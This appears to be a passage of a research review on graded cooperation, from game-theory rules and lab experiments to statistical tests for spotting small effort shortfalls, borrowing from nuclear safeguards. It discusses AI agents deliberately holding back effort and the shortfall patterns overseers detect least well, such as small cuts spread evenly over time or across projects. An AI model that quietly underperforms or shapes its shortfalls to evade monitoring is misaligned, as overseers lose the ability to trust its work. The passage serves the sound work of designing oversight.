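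Their results are less encouraging than Wahl and Nowak's. The generous strategy resists variants close to itself, but uncooperative strategies can always eventually invade the population. Simulated outcomes ranged from a stable mix of cooperative strategies to complete collapse, depending on how much new variants differed from their parents. Cooperation was also harder to start and to defend when each extra unit of help cost more than the last, as it does in the investment game.

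André and Day found a similar trade-off. To restore contributions to the optimum, a rule has to return more than it receives when the partner gives too little, but a partner that gives far too little can exploit this. A rule that responds very well to cuts of 5% can therefore still be easy to exploit with a cut of 80%.

### Raising the stakes

All these rules work best with a high opening offer, which a defector can exploit. Raise-the-stakes, a strategy Roberts and Sherratt proposed in 1998, avoids this by starting small. As Van den Bergh and Dewitte (2006) describe it in *The robustness of the "Raise-The-Stakes" strategy*, a player first invests a minimal amount, then adds a little each time, but only if the partner matched or exceeded the player's last investment.

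For example, two agents that start by investing 10 units and add 10 per round reach 100 in the tenth round. If the partner turns out to be a defector, the agent loses 10 units instead of the 100 it would have lost by starting at 100. But two cooperators each invest only 550 units over those ten rounds, when they could have invested 1,000. If a partner gives slightly less, the agent doesn't increase its investment, and an agent that also matches the lower offer cuts its investment by the amount the partner held back.

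Killingback and Doebeli objected in 1999 that evolution would erode the strategy. On a continuous scale, a slightly less generous variant is always possible. If it does slightly better, it spreads, and an even less generous variant can then replace it, and so on until players defect. Roberts and Sherratt replied that real investments come in minimum units, so a player that gives less has to withhold at least one whole unit and so misses out on the next increase.

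Whether the reply works for AI agents depends on the task. Test cases and files come in whole units, so the least a reviewer can skip is one test or one file. But the care it spends on each file has no obvious smallest unit. Whoever sets up the work could split a review into separate checks to create units, though an agent might still do each check slightly less carefully.

By 2002 the two sides had published further models, and they agreed on at least one point. Van den Bergh and Dewitte cite work by both sides for the prediction that a player should match a partner's low investment.

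Van den Bergh and Dewitte had 57 students play a game in which they received 10 coins per round and chose how many to give away. The partner received double the number given. Each student played four games of ten rounds, supposedly against other people but in fact against a program. The program opened every game with six coins. In two games it then matched the student's previous gift, and in the other two it gave one coin less than that.

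Students gradually gave more to the matching program and less to the one that undercut them by a coin, though they didn't stop giving altogether. Against the undercutting program, they earned 131.9 coins on average and the program earned 131.1. A student who opened with six coins and then copied the program exactly would have earned 130, and the program 145. So on average, students seem to have cut their gifts faster than exact matchers would.

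The games against the matching program illustrate both sides of the raise-the-stakes dispute. Students earned 162.6 coins and the program earned 165.1, because its gifts were always one step behind when the students increased theirs. A less generous player can therefore finish slightly ahead of one that raises the stakes, which is what Killingback and Doebeli's objection depends on. But the students earned about 30 coins more than they did against the undercutter.

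In half the games, a message warned students that a server problem might alter some of their choices. The warning made them less willing to increase their gifts, and they gave the undercutter no extra leeway, even though a missing coin might have been an accident. The program never changed a choice, so the experiment measures only the effect of expecting errors. The undercutting was also constant, which is hard to mistake for a server problem. Van den Bergh and Dewitte suggest that occasional undercutting might be a fairer test.

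### Responding to results instead of actions

An agent often can't see how much its partner contributed, but it can see its own payoff. In *The continuous prisoner's dilemma and the evolution of cooperation* (2002), Killingback and Doebeli propose a rule based on that payoff, in which players invest more when they profit from the interaction. In the simplest version, an agent's next investment is a constant plus β times its last payoff. If its partner starts to skim code reviews, more bugs get through, the agent's payoff falls, and it puts less work into its own reviews.

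Killingback and Doebeli found, by analysis and simulation, that cooperation can grow gradually from nothing under such rules and then persist, provided the response is strong enough. As André and Day restate this condition, β must exceed C′(0)/(B′(0)² − C′(0)²), where B′(0) and C′(0) are the slopes of the benefit and cost curves at zero investment. With the code-review payoffs, this threshold is 1/(4 − 1), or one-third.

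The weakness is that an agent's payoff also depends on its own costs. When it reacts to a cut by investing less, its costs fall, so its payoff partly recovers and its investment rises partway back. The overall slope of its response is βB′/(1 + βC′). At the joint optimum B′ and C′ are equal, so the slope is below 1 however large β is. In the investment game both are 3 at the optimum, so with β = 1 the slope is 0.75. A partner that invests 0.1 less then saves about 0.3 in costs and loses only about 0.23 in benefits.

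André and Day conclude that no single payoff-based rule can resist every small variant. They do not dispute that cooperation can survive under such rules, perhaps through a lasting mix of strategies, as the 2002 simulations suggest. In practice, an agent's results may also get worse because its task became harder, and a rule based only on payoffs would penalize its partner for that.

### Learning agents that estimate a partner's cooperation

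The rules so far assume that an agent can choose any contribution. An agent with only two actions can still respond by degrees by changing how often it cooperates. *Reactive Learning Strategies for Iterated Games* (McAvoy and Nowak, 2019) studies players that gradually adjust their probability of cooperating in response to the opponent's actions. A player that cooperates 90% of the time might drop to 72% after one defection and lower after a second. McAvoy and Nowak prove that every linear rule of this kind corresponds to a strategy that depends only on the last round, and vice versa.

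In richer environments, an agent first has to work out how cooperative its partner is. Wang and colleagues, whose blends of cooperative and defecting policies are described above, trained a neural network to estimate this from a sequence of observed moves. During play, their agent keeps updating the estimate and answers with a policy slightly more cooperative than the one it detects. Two such agents can therefore make each other more cooperative. In two simulated fruit-collecting games, the agents reached mutual cooperation with copies of themselves and also did well against opponents that switched between fixed policies.

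This is a generous matching rule, but it may be imprecise when the shortfall is small. The network was trained on examples with only two labels, 1 for the cooperative policy and 0 for the defecting one, so it has to infer the levels of cooperation in between. The blended policies provide only a ranking, so "slightly more cooperative" has no fixed size. An agent that slightly overestimates its partner's cooperation could keep giving too much without detecting the shortfall.

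*Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) combines several of the ideas above in one formula. If a is the agent's last cooperation level and b its partner's, the next level is

αa + (1 − α)(r + (1 − r)b).

The number α is the agent's inertia. The incentive r closes part of the gap between the partner's level and full cooperation, so r = 0.2 means the agent forgives a fifth of the shortfall. The incentive shrinks when the partner gives less than the agent, grows when the partner gives more, and occasionally gets a random boost.

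Suppose the agent is at 0.9, its partner is at 0.8, α is 0.5 and r starts at 0.2. If r falls by the full difference between them, it becomes 0.1. The agent then aims for 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82 and, because of its inertia, moves to 0.86. A partner that repeatedly gives less will soon use up the agent's generosity, but a single bad round does little damage.

The same work considers groups in which agents can't repay each other directly. A might review B's code, B review C's, and C review A's. If C starts to skim, A has no help to withhold from C. It can only do less for B, which may then do less for C. When each agent passes on 80% of a shortfall, C loses 64% (0.8²) as much help as it withheld. In a ring of four the figure is 51%, and in a ring of five it is 41%. With the code-review payoffs, an agent gains by short-changing once the figure is below 50%, so this rule would protect a ring of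 four but not one of five, even with perfectly patient agents. The innocent agents in between also lose help.

The 2022 system is designed to avoid such problems by estimating who could help whom and how much each agent is helping now, then choosing a separate cooperation level for each partner. The researchers tested it in a game where four agents collect coloured coins in separate rooms. An agent gains 2 points whenever anyone collects a coin of its colour and loses 1 when it collects a coin of another colour, so a helper loses less than its partner gains. The system did better than selfish agents and ordinary pairwise tit-for-tat, although it had trouble estimating which agents could help which.

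## Experiments that compare two choices with many

The rules for responding to a partner assume that agents can choose from many levels of cooperation. Several laboratory experiments have tested whether people cooperate more when they have that freedom, with conflicting results. In these experiments, some participants could choose only full cooperation or none, while others could also choose levels in between.

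### A slider against two buttons

The largest drop in cooperation occurred in the experiment by Martinez-Martinez and Normann, which used the neutral, offensive and defensive games described above. Its 142 participants each played 21 games in groups of two, three, four, six or nine. In half the sessions, participants chose between two buttons, and in the other half they used a slider that they could set anywhere between 0 and 1. In both versions they could change their choice at any moment, and each game ended at a random time, after 60 seconds on average. Mutual cooperation always paid 14 and mutual defection 10, and the other key payoffs also stayed the same as groups grew, so sustaining cooperation required no more patience in larger groups. The chance that a game would continue was high enough to make full cooperation stable in every version.

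With two buttons, average cooperation was 57% in pairs and 13% in groups of nine. Pairs and groups of three learned to cooperate, with rates 29 and 45 percentage points higher, respectively, in the last seven games than in the first seven. With the slider, cooperation was much lower and mostly declined from one game to the next. Only a few pairs, and no larger groups, reached full cooperation, although everyone could set the slider to 1.

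In a regression, which estimates several influences at once, the slider has a coefficient of −0.289 on the scale from 0 to 1. This coefficient is the gap for a hypothetical group with no members, because the gap narrows by 0.036 with each member. For a neutral game of average length halfway through a session, the same estimates imply a drop of about 0.25 in pairs and almost none in groups of nine, where cooperation was already low and had little room to fall. The estimates are less certain than 142 participants would suggest, because each version had only three sessions and people in the same session influenced one another.

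The slider let players raise the stakes gradually, but Martinez-Martinez and Normann found that too few were willing to go first.

### Many levels and many moments

The slider let participants choose among many levels, but both versions also let them act at many moments. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) measured the effect of timing separately. Their participants had only two actions and played in pairs for 60 seconds. In one version they could switch at any time and see their partner's current choice. In the others, the 60 seconds contained either eight moves or one. The median share of time in which both cooperated was 89% with free switching, 25% with eight moves and zero with one. In further sessions, cooperation rose steadily as the moves became shorter, and with 60 one-second moves it was close to the level with free switching.

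Since everyone knew when the game would end, cooperation should have unravelled from the last moment backwards. Instead, most pairs cooperated until the final few seconds. Friedman and Oprea explain this by how little a player risks by cooperating until the partner defects. Mutual cooperation pays 10 points over the whole period and cooperating alone pays nothing. Let x be the payoff from defecting alone and y the payoff from mutual defection. Compared with a perfectly timed defection, a player who waits too long misses the extra x − 10 that it could have earned before the partner reacted. It also misses y while it is itself reacting to the partner's defection. If a reaction takes a fraction τ of the period, the loss is

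(x − 10 + y)τ.

With the easiest payoffs, x = 14 and y = 4, a player loses 8τ points by waiting, where τ is the fraction of the period a reaction takes. When participants could switch freely, they typically answered a defection in 0.62 seconds, about 1% of the period, so they lost about 0.08 points. With eight moves, a reaction took an eighth of the period, so they lost a full point. These losses double with the hardest payoffs, x = 18 and y = 8. Median cooperation under those payoffs was 81% with free switching but zero with eight moves.

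One participant found a way to defect partially with only two buttons. She switched to defection for an instant and returned to cooperation before her partner reacted, which earned her a fraction of a cent, and she repeated this many times. She stopped when her partner defected too. Few participants did this consistently, but it shows that a player can defect partially by defecting briefly as well as by slightly reducing effort.

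Reaction speed and fineness of choice therefore affect cooperation separately. Fast reactions greatly increased cooperation in Friedman and Oprea's experiment, while the slider reduced it among people who could all react fast. For AI agents, what matters is how soon a partner can see a cut in cooperation and respond, relative to the length of the job. Two agents that see each other's work only at the end are playing the one-move version of the game, even if they write code in seconds.

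### Where intermediate choices helped

In *Choice Flexibility and Long-Run Cooperation*, Camera, Kim and Rojo Arjona (2022) found that intermediate choices helped only among strangers. Their 384 students played a helping game in which one player in each pair had 6 points and could give some up to help the other. Players swapped roles every round. In some games they kept the same partner. In others, a computer re-paired the members of a 12-person group each round and showed them only the group's average effort, so they could not build a reputation or repay a particular person. Each game lasted at least 16 rounds, then had an 80% chance of continuing after each round.

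In all four versions, the receiver got 15 points if the giver gave up all 6. In the all-or-nothing version, the giver could choose only 0 or 6. The other three allowed steps of half a point and differed in how much the receiver got when the giver gave up only some of the points. In the linear version, the receiver got 2.5 points for every point given up. In the other two, the receiver got 1.5 for every point, and a single bonus of 6 if the giver gave up more than 1 point (the early threshold) or more than 4.5 (the late threshold).

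| Version | Receiver's benefit from an effort of 1.5 | Average cooperation, strangers | Average cooperation, fixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | not available | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Late bonus | 2.25 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Linear | 3.75 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Early bonus | 8.25 | 0.62 | 0.83 |

Camera and colleagues describe the increase among strangers as roughly 50% in some versions, but their averages imply 32% in the linear version and 41% with the early bonus. The evidence for an increase is strong with the early bonus (p = 0.004) and weaker in the linear version (p = 0.06). In the early-bonus version, the groups' earnings rose from 44% to 70% of the possible surplus, a larger increase than in their effort, because small efforts produced so much.

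In the first round of a game among strangers, about 20 percentage points fewer givers gave nothing in the linear and early-bonus versions than in the all-or-nothing version. The share who gave everything did not change significantly, so the initial gain seems to have come from people who would otherwise have given nothing. Very few chose an obvious compromise, either the midpoint of 3 or the first level that earned a bonus.

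### Public goods and one-shot games

There is less evidence from public goods games. Gangadharan and Nikiforakis (2009), in *Does the size of the action set matter for cooperation?*, report that groups of four cooperated more when they had fewer choices. Later papers describe this result differently. Camera and colleagues cite it as evidence that two choices produce more cooperation, while Martinez-Martinez and Normann say that the effect appeared only in the early rounds and not at all in pairs. Schniter, Sheremeta and Shields (2015), in *The Problem with All-or-nothing Trust Games*, say that contributions did not differ. These accounts could all be right if a brief early effect in groups of four disappears when researchers average over all rounds and both group sizes. The experiment only weakly supports a lasting effect.

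Martinez-Martinez and Normann also cite *An experimental study of finitely and infinitely repeated linear public goods games* (Lugovskyy, Puzzello and colleagues, 2017), which found somewhat higher cooperation with two choices than with many when the number of rounds was fixed. Camera and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Lugovskyy and co-workers that found no effect of the number of choices in fixed pairs without a known last round. According to Schniter and colleagues, Cadsby and Maynes found in 1999 that people in a public goods game with a threshold contributed less when they had to give all or nothing.

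Heuer and Orland (2019), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, removed repetition. Each of their 97 students played once against ten others and made all ten decisions at once. Some had to cooperate with everyone or no one, while others chose how many of the ten to cooperate with. The second group's choice was therefore graded across partners, but each partner still received full cooperation or none. Similarly, an AI agent reviewing ten changes might check six thoroughly and approve the other four unread.

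Students cooperated 75% of the time when they had to treat everyone alike and 60% when they could choose how many people to cooperate with. Heuer and Orland had expected the opposite, because a student who feared exploitation could use that choice to cooperate less instead of not at all. The difference shrinks to 11 percentage points and is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.137) after adjusting for students' expectations and how many other participants they knew. Students who could choose the number also matched their cooperation more closely to what they expected from others.

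### Building trust in steps

Intermediate choices can also help people test a partner they don't yet trust. In *Building trust*, Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021) compared gradual and all-or-nothing trust in an experiment with 684 students. In each round of the gradual version, a sender chose no, low, medium or high trust. The all-or-nothing version offered only no trust and high trust. In both versions, the receiver then either returned the trust or defaulted. One receiver in eight was a program that always returned trust.

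In the basic version, a sender got 24 points by not trusting. High trust brought 56 if the receiver returned it and 0 if not, while low trust brought 32 or 20 in the same two cases. Testing a receiver with low trust therefore risked 4 points instead of 24. As theory predicted, senders usually began with low trust. But starting small delays the gains from full cooperation, as it does in the raise-the-stakes strategy.

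Whether this caution is worthwhile depends on how many receivers are trustworthy. Suppose that a sender trusts fully until the first default, and that the game continues with a probability of 75% after each round. With a trustworthy receiver, the sender earns an average of 56/(1 − 0.75) = 224 points. With a receiver that defaults at once, the sender gets 0 in the first round and 24 in each later round, or 72 points on average. A sender that never trusts earns an average of 96. Full trust therefore earns more than never trusting if more than (96 − 72)/(224 − 72), or about 16%, of receivers are trustworthy. In the all-or-nothing game, enough receivers returned trust for most senders to take the risk. The pairs' joint earnings reached 0.46 in that game and 0.33 in the gradual one, on a scale from 0 (no trust) to 1 (full trust that receivers always return).

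In the riskiest version, three of the eight receivers were programs that always defaulted, and returned trust was worth less to the sender. Full trust was profitable only if at least a third of receivers were trustworthy. Joint earnings were 0.01 with all-or-nothing trust and 0.13 with gradual trust. In two intermediate versions, joint earnings did not differ significantly between all-or-nothing and gradual trust.

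For AI agents, this suggests starting with small tasks when unreliable partners are common, and going straight to full cooperation when most partners are known to be reliable. A short job leaves less time to make up for a slow start.

The trust game by Schniter and colleagues also tested whether people respond differently to a full contribution when a smaller one was possible. Half of the 248 participants received $10 and could invest it with another person, who received three times the amount and decided how much to return. Investors who could choose any amount invested $5.50 on average, compared with $7.71 when they had to invest all or nothing. But people who received a full $10 investment returned $12.71 when the investor could have chosen a smaller amount, and $10.03 when the only alternative was nothing. The statistical evidence for this difference is borderline (p = 0.053), but it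 fits the explanation that people give more credit for full cooperation when the other person could have held back a little. Investors earned about the same in both versions, so only the recipients benefited from the extra investment in the all-or-nothing version.

### Explaining the conflict

Part of the conflict may come from rounding. Someone who would like to cooperate at 0.6 has to pick 1 or 0 when there are only two choices. Having two choices will therefore raise average cooperation if most people lean towards cooperating and round up, and lower it if most lean the other way. This fits Heuer and Orland's students, who expected others to cooperate around 60% of the time. It also fits the strangers in the helping game, whose cooperation was below half with two choices and rose in two of the three graded versions. By the same reasoning, the slider should have raised cooperation in groups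 of nine, where it was far below half with two buttons, but the slider brought no clear gain.

The return on small efforts explains the differences among the graded helping games better than it explains the results with the slider. As shown earlier, cooperating halfway pays three times as much in the offensive game as in the defensive game. If a high return on small efforts were enough to raise cooperation, the slider should have worked better in the offensive game. Yet Martinez-Martinez and Normann found that neither set of payoffs significantly affected cooperation with the slider.

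This explanation predicts that intermediate choices help AI agents when a little work produces most of the value and the alternative is to do nothing. For example, a quick code review may catch the most obvious bugs. An all-or-nothing commitment would be safer for step-level goods such as proofs.

Whether people keep the same partner also explains only some of the results. Fixed pairs in the helping game already cooperated at 0.81 with two choices, so intermediate levels had little room to raise cooperation. By analogy, intermediate choices should help most among agents that a scheduler keeps assigning to new partners, and help little in pairs that work together for a long time. But pairs with a slider also stayed together throughout each game, and they cooperated much less than pairs with two buttons.

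Whether players can identify defectors does not explain the conflicting results either. In groups of three or more, Martinez-Martinez and Normann's participants couldn't see who had held back. In pairs, the defector's identity is obvious, but the slider still reduced cooperation. Strangers in the helping game could not identify defectors over time, yet intermediate choices helped them.

Identifying defectors may still matter in larger groups of agents. If an agent's three partners give an average of two-thirds of the full amount, one may have given nothing while the other two gave everything, or all three may have held back a third. With logs of individual contributions, agents could tell these cases apart and respond to the right partner before others in the group also gave less. None of these experiments tested this by changing only what participants could see about each other.

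Uncertainty about what others intend is probably the best remaining explanation of the difference between the two kinds of pairs. In the helping game, one player moved first and could give all 6 points to show what level it wanted. With the slider, both players chose a starting level at the same time, so neither knew whether the other was aiming for 1, 0.7 or 0. A low setting could be a cautious start or an attempt to take advantage. With two buttons, players had only one cooperative level to agree on.

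The standard measure of this uncertainty leaves out the last point. It is how confident a player must be that others will cooperate when the only choices are a fixed cooperation level and full defection. For full cooperation among strangers in the helping game, a giver must believe that each of the other five initial givers has about a 76% chance of cooperating. For an effort of 1.5 points, the required confidence falls to about 62% with the early bonus and rises to about 91% with the late one, which fits the results. In the linear version, it stays at 76% for every level, so this measure can't explain why intermediate choices helped there. It also can't explain the slider's effect in the neutral game, where a lower common level reduces all gains and losses in the same proportion.

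If uncertainty about the intended level of cooperation is the main problem, very fast agents with finely graded choices could do well or badly. They could respond to a small cut in cooperation before it became profitable, but they could also match each other's cautious choices and reduce cooperation just as quickly. Agreeing on a level beforehand, or letting one agent move first, should help. Martinez-Martinez and Normann cite two group experiments in which communication improved cooperation, though neither compared graded choices with a choice between two options.

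## How much evidence it takes to see a small shortfall

An agent can respond to a partner's small cut in effort only if it can tell the cut from bad luck. Even an agent that always does its best fails some tasks, so its results vary from one batch of work to the next, and this variation can mask a small deliberate shortfall. The number of results an observer needs to detect a shortfall depends mostly on its size.

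### Testing a success rate

Suppose that an agent working at full effort completes 80% of its tasks, that its overseer knows this figure, and that each task succeeds or fails independently. Out of 100 tasks, the agent completes 80 on average, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4. The overseer raises an alarm if the number of completed tasks falls below a chosen threshold.

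The test's false-alarm rate is the probability of an alarm when the agent did not hold back, and its detection power is the probability of an alarm when it did. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the alarm threshold has to be about 73 tasks in 100, which is 1.645 standard deviations below the honest average. For 90% power, the average of an agent that holds back has to be at least another 1.282 standard deviations below the threshold. The shortfall must therefore be at least 2.927 standard deviations, or about 12 tasks in 100.

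With more tasks, the observed success rate varies less. To detect a drop of d from an honest rate p, the overseer needs

n = 2.927² × p(1 − p)/d²

tasks. For the 80% agent, about 137 tasks reveal a drop of 10 percentage points, and about 3,400 reveal a drop of 2 points. Because the formula squares d, a drop one-fifth as large takes 25 times as many tasks.

The formula assumes that the agent's results vary as much after the drop as before, but they vary slightly more at 70% than at 80%. The formula in *Sample sizes required*, from the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, accounts for this and gives about 155 and 3,530 tasks. With only 137 tasks, the chance of detecting a 10-point drop is about 87%.

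The number of tasks needed to detect a cut rises with the inverse square of its size, which favours agents that make small cuts. In the investment game, a 1% cut saved the agent about a tenth as much as a 10% cut. If the success rate falls in proportion to the cooperation level, the simpler formula gives about 210 tasks to detect the 10% cut and about 21,000 to detect the 1% cut. By the time each is detected, the agent making the 10% cut has left about 17 tasks undone, and the agent making the 1% cut has left about 170.

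### When the honest rate is uncertain

Overseers rarely know an agent's honest success rate exactly. If they estimate it from a comparison group, chance variation in that group adds to the variation in the agent's own results. When the agent and the comparison group do equal numbers of tasks, detecting a 10-point drop takes about 274 tasks from each, and detecting a 2-point drop takes about 6,900. More tasks from the agent can't make up for too few from the comparison group. If the comparison group has done 1,000 tasks, no drop below 3.7 points is detectable with 90% power, however many tasks the agent does.

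Giving both sides the same tasks reduces the number needed, because a hard task then counts against both. Miller (2024) uses this paired design in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* to calculate how many questions are needed to compare two language models. If the two sets of results have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the number of tasks needed to detect a 10-point drop, to about 137 per side. The usual test for paired results uses only the tasks where one side succeeded and the other failed. Even so, a small test set can reliably reveal only large differences, as Card and colleagues (2020) point out in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*.

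Overseers can also have each side attempt each task several times. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an example from Miller in which more responses per question reduce the smallest detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%. Repeated attempts average out an agent's inconsistency but not the luck of which tasks it got. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing models, warns that counting repeated attempts at the same task as independent results makes the error look smaller than it is.

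None of this helps if the baseline already includes the shortfall. An agent that has held back from the start will match its own past record, and a second copy of the same model may hold back in the same way.

### What pooling records does

An overseer who combines records can detect a much smaller percentage shortfall, but the number of tasks that can go missing undetected still grows as more records are combined. The table uses the same 5% false-alarm rate and 90% power, with a known baseline of 80%.

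| Tasks in the record | Standard deviation of tasks completed | Shortfall the test can detect | Share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 12 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 13 | 37 | 3.7% |
| 10,000 | 40 | 117 | 1.2% |

The smallest total shortfall that can be detected grows with the square root of the number of tasks. With 100 times as many tasks, that total is ten times as large, but as a share of the tasks it is only a tenth of what it was. A hundred partners that each see 100 of an agent's tasks might all overlook a shortfall of 2 points that would be obvious in their combined records. To combine their records, the partners need to know that they dealt with the same agent, and they need comparable measures of success.

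### Nuclear material accounting

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem when they check whether a plant has secretly diverted material. Avenhaus (1982) describes the method in *Analysis of Decision Procedures for a Sequence of Inventory Periods*. Inspectors take the stock at the start of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with the stock they actually find. If no material was diverted and the measurements were perfect, the difference would be zero. Because real measurements contain errors, inspectors test whether the difference is too large for those errors to explain.

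*Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg, 1985) analyses a model plant where the standard deviation for one period is 4 kg of plutonium. With a 5% false-alarm rate and 95% power, the smallest detectable loss is 13.2 kg over one period and 19.9 kg over two, only about 50% more. The two-period figure would be 18.7 kg if the errors were fully independent, but some measurement errors persist from one period to the next.

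Inspectors distinguish abrupt diversion, where a large amount disappears at once, from protracted diversion, where small amounts disappear over a long time. They don't know which to expect, and a diverter can choose whatever pattern is hardest to detect. Avenhaus therefore looks for the test with the highest guaranteed power, meaning the best chance of detecting the diversion when the diverter spreads a given total over a fixed period in that hardest-to-detect way.

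That test uses only the overall balance for the whole period and ignores every inventory taken in between. Its power depends only on the total loss, however the diverter spreads it. The diverter's best response is to take more in periods whose measurement errors contribute more to the error in the total, which means taking equal amounts if errors are independent and equally large in every period. Even an inspector who knew this pattern in advance could do no better than test the total, so neither side can gain by changing its approach.

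Annual balances of nuclear material are more likely than monthly ones to reveal a diversion when the diverter spreads the removals over time in the way that is hardest to detect. Some people in the 1980s expected monthly balances to detect more, as Bonner, Burr and colleagues (2017) recall in *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards*.

The same holds for an agent that does 10,000 tasks in 100 batches of 100. If the overseer tested each batch with a 5% false-alarm rate, an honest agent would almost certainly set off an alarm in at least one batch. To keep the rate at 5% for the whole series, the overseer has to lower the threshold for each batch from about 73 completed tasks to about 67. The table gives the approximate power of both methods.

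| Shortfall | Test of the total | Separate test of each batch |
|---|---|---|
| 117 tasks, spread evenly | 90% | 13% |
| 20 tasks, spread evenly | 13% | 6% |
| 20 tasks, all in one batch | 13% | 92% |

Testing every batch is very good at catching an agent that does one batch badly, but it rarely catches one that occasionally skips a task.

Someone diverting nuclear material can also spread the loss over different kinds of material. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, by Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, explains that inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency report the probability of detecting the diversion pattern that is hardest to detect. In the paper's example of a uranium plant, that pattern takes about a fifth of the target amount from depleted uranium and the rest from enriched uranium, and inspectors would detect it only 11.2% of the time.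 An agent that works on several projects could similarly hold back a little on each, so separate checks by project may miss what a joint check would find.

### Checking as results arrive

A test of the total gives a result only at the end of the period, whereas a sequential test is updated after every task and can stop early. In the classic version, devised by Abraham Wald, the overseer keeps a running score of how much better the results fit a success rate of 70% than one of 80%. Each failure adds 0.405 to the score and each success subtracts 0.134. With the error rates used above, the overseer raises an alarm if the score reaches about 2.89 and clears the agent if it falls to about −2.25. This takes about 84 tasks on average if the agent has dropped to 70% and 78 if it hasn't, compared with 155 for a test of fixed length.

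Avenhaus doubts that Wald's test suits nuclear accounting, partly because inspectors have to report on fixed dates and the test may not have reached a decision by then. Overseers of AI agents may have more freedom to wait. But the test also assumes that the agent's success rate stays the same. If an agent begins to hold back after a long good record, its earlier successes can keep the test from detecting the change.

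Page's test, a form of cumulative sum, avoids this. After each batch, the overseer calculates

new score = max(0, old score + shortfall − k)

and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a limit h. The shortfall is the number of tasks by which the batch fell below 80, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. With k = 2 and h = 20, an agent that completes 76 tasks per batch adds 2 points on average and reaches the limit after about ten batches. An honest agent's score keeps returning to zero. Since it never goes below zero, the agent can't build up credit to use later.

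JMP, a maker of statistical software, publishes average waiting times for this method and for the Shewhart chart, which judges each result separately. The table converts JMP's figures to batches of 100 tasks with a standard deviation of 4.

| Drop per batch | Batches until alarm, judged separately | Batches until alarm, cumulative sum | Tasks missing by then, cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370 | 465 | 0 |
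| 1 | 281 | 139 | 139 |
| 2 | 155 | 38 | 76 |
| 4 | 44 | 10.4 | 42 |
| 12 | 2 | 2.6 | 31 |

The cumulative sum detects small drops much faster and very large ones slightly slower, and it takes longer to raise a first false alarm against an honest agent. But an agent that skips one task per batch still skips more than four times as many tasks in total before being detected as one that skips twelve. *Sequential Methods to Detect Material Losses* (1988) looks for tests that minimise the largest expected total a diverter could take.

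According to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, k should be half the drop the overseer most wants to detect. A smaller k suits smaller drops but makes the test slower to react to large ones.

### Speed against sensitivity

*Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy* points out that no test is both the fastest and the most sensitive. The best procedure for a fixed period has an explicit formula, but for monitoring with no end date, Avenhaus (1984) could offer only a general framework and some plausible procedures in *Decision Procedures for Material Balance Sequences*.

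The 1985 study by Avenhaus and colleagues shows how much the choice of test can matter. They simulated 60 periods at the model plant with a total false-alarm rate of 5%. One test used the running total of the balances. Another applied a cumulative sum to the difference between each balance and the value predicted from earlier balances.

| Loss of plutonium | Running total | Cumulative sum of differences from prediction | Best possible test for that pattern |
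|---|---|---|---|
| 50 kg, in only some periods | 6–12% | 94.5–99.9% | 99.9% |
| 50 kg, spread over all periods | 8.5% | 5.3% | 9.3% |
| 500 kg, spread over all periods | 90% | 26% | 94.5% |

The cumulative sum test caught almost every loss that started or stopped during the 60 periods. When the same 50 kg disappeared at a steady rate throughout, the test did hardly better than an alarm that goes off at random 5% of the time. This is a serious failure, because inspectors treat 8 kg of plutonium as a significant quantity. The test probably missed the steady loss because it looks like a constant instrument error, which becomes part of the test's baseline. An overseer who compares an agent only with its own recent past has the same weakness, and would notice a sudden decline but miss an agent that has always worked at 0.95.

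Avenhaus and colleagues therefore suggest using one test of each kind. Avenhaus reported in 1982 that experts rejected large batteries of tests because nobody could control the combined false-alarm rate. With two tests this is easy, since each can have half the allowance. Covering both patterns this way seems to reduce power only a little. In the example with 100 batches, giving 2.5% to the test of the total and 2.5% to the batch tests reduces the power against 117 evenly spread tasks from 90% to about 83%, and the power against 20 tasks in one batch from 92% to about 90%.

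Bonner and colleagues obtained similar results by combining two cumulative sums, one tuned to large losses and one to small losses. In simulations of twelve monthly balances, the combination detected an evenly spread loss 74% of the time, compared with 82% for the best possible test. It detected a sudden loss 80% to 98% of the time, depending on the month.

### Errors that don't average out

In those simulations, measurement errors in neighbouring months partly cancelled out. When Bonner and colleagues made errors in different months positively correlated, the best possible power to detect the evenly spread loss fell from 82% to 15%, and to 11% with stronger correlation. With positively correlated errors, an instrument that reads too high one month will probably read too high the next, so further readings add little information.

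AI agents' results can be correlated for similar reasons. One broken tool may affect all twenty tasks in a batch from the same codebase. If the correlation between their results is 0.1, the batch provides about as much information as seven independent tasks, and detecting a 2-point drop takes nearly 10,000 tasks instead of 3,400. Some influences affect the entire record, such as a change in the kind of work the agent receives. If these typically shift its success rate by 1 point, a drop smaller than about 2.9 points can't be detected reliably, however many tasks the record includes.

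Ignoring correlation also produces false alarms. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. With standard errors that far off, a test designed to raise false alarms 5% of the time would raise them 16% to 26% of the time. The usual remedy is to treat related results, such as answers to several paraphrases of one question, as a single group when estimating the standard error.

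### Work without an agreed score

The figures so far assume that we know whether each task succeeded. For a code review or a research summary, someone has to judge the quality and will sometimes be wrong. If a judge gets 10% of successes and 10% of failures wrong, an honest agent that succeeds 80% of the time appears to succeed 74% of the time, and a real drop of 2 points appears as a drop of 1.6. Detecting that drop takes about 6,400 tasks, nearly twice as many as with a perfect judge. If the judge's error rate is 20%, it takes about 13,000.

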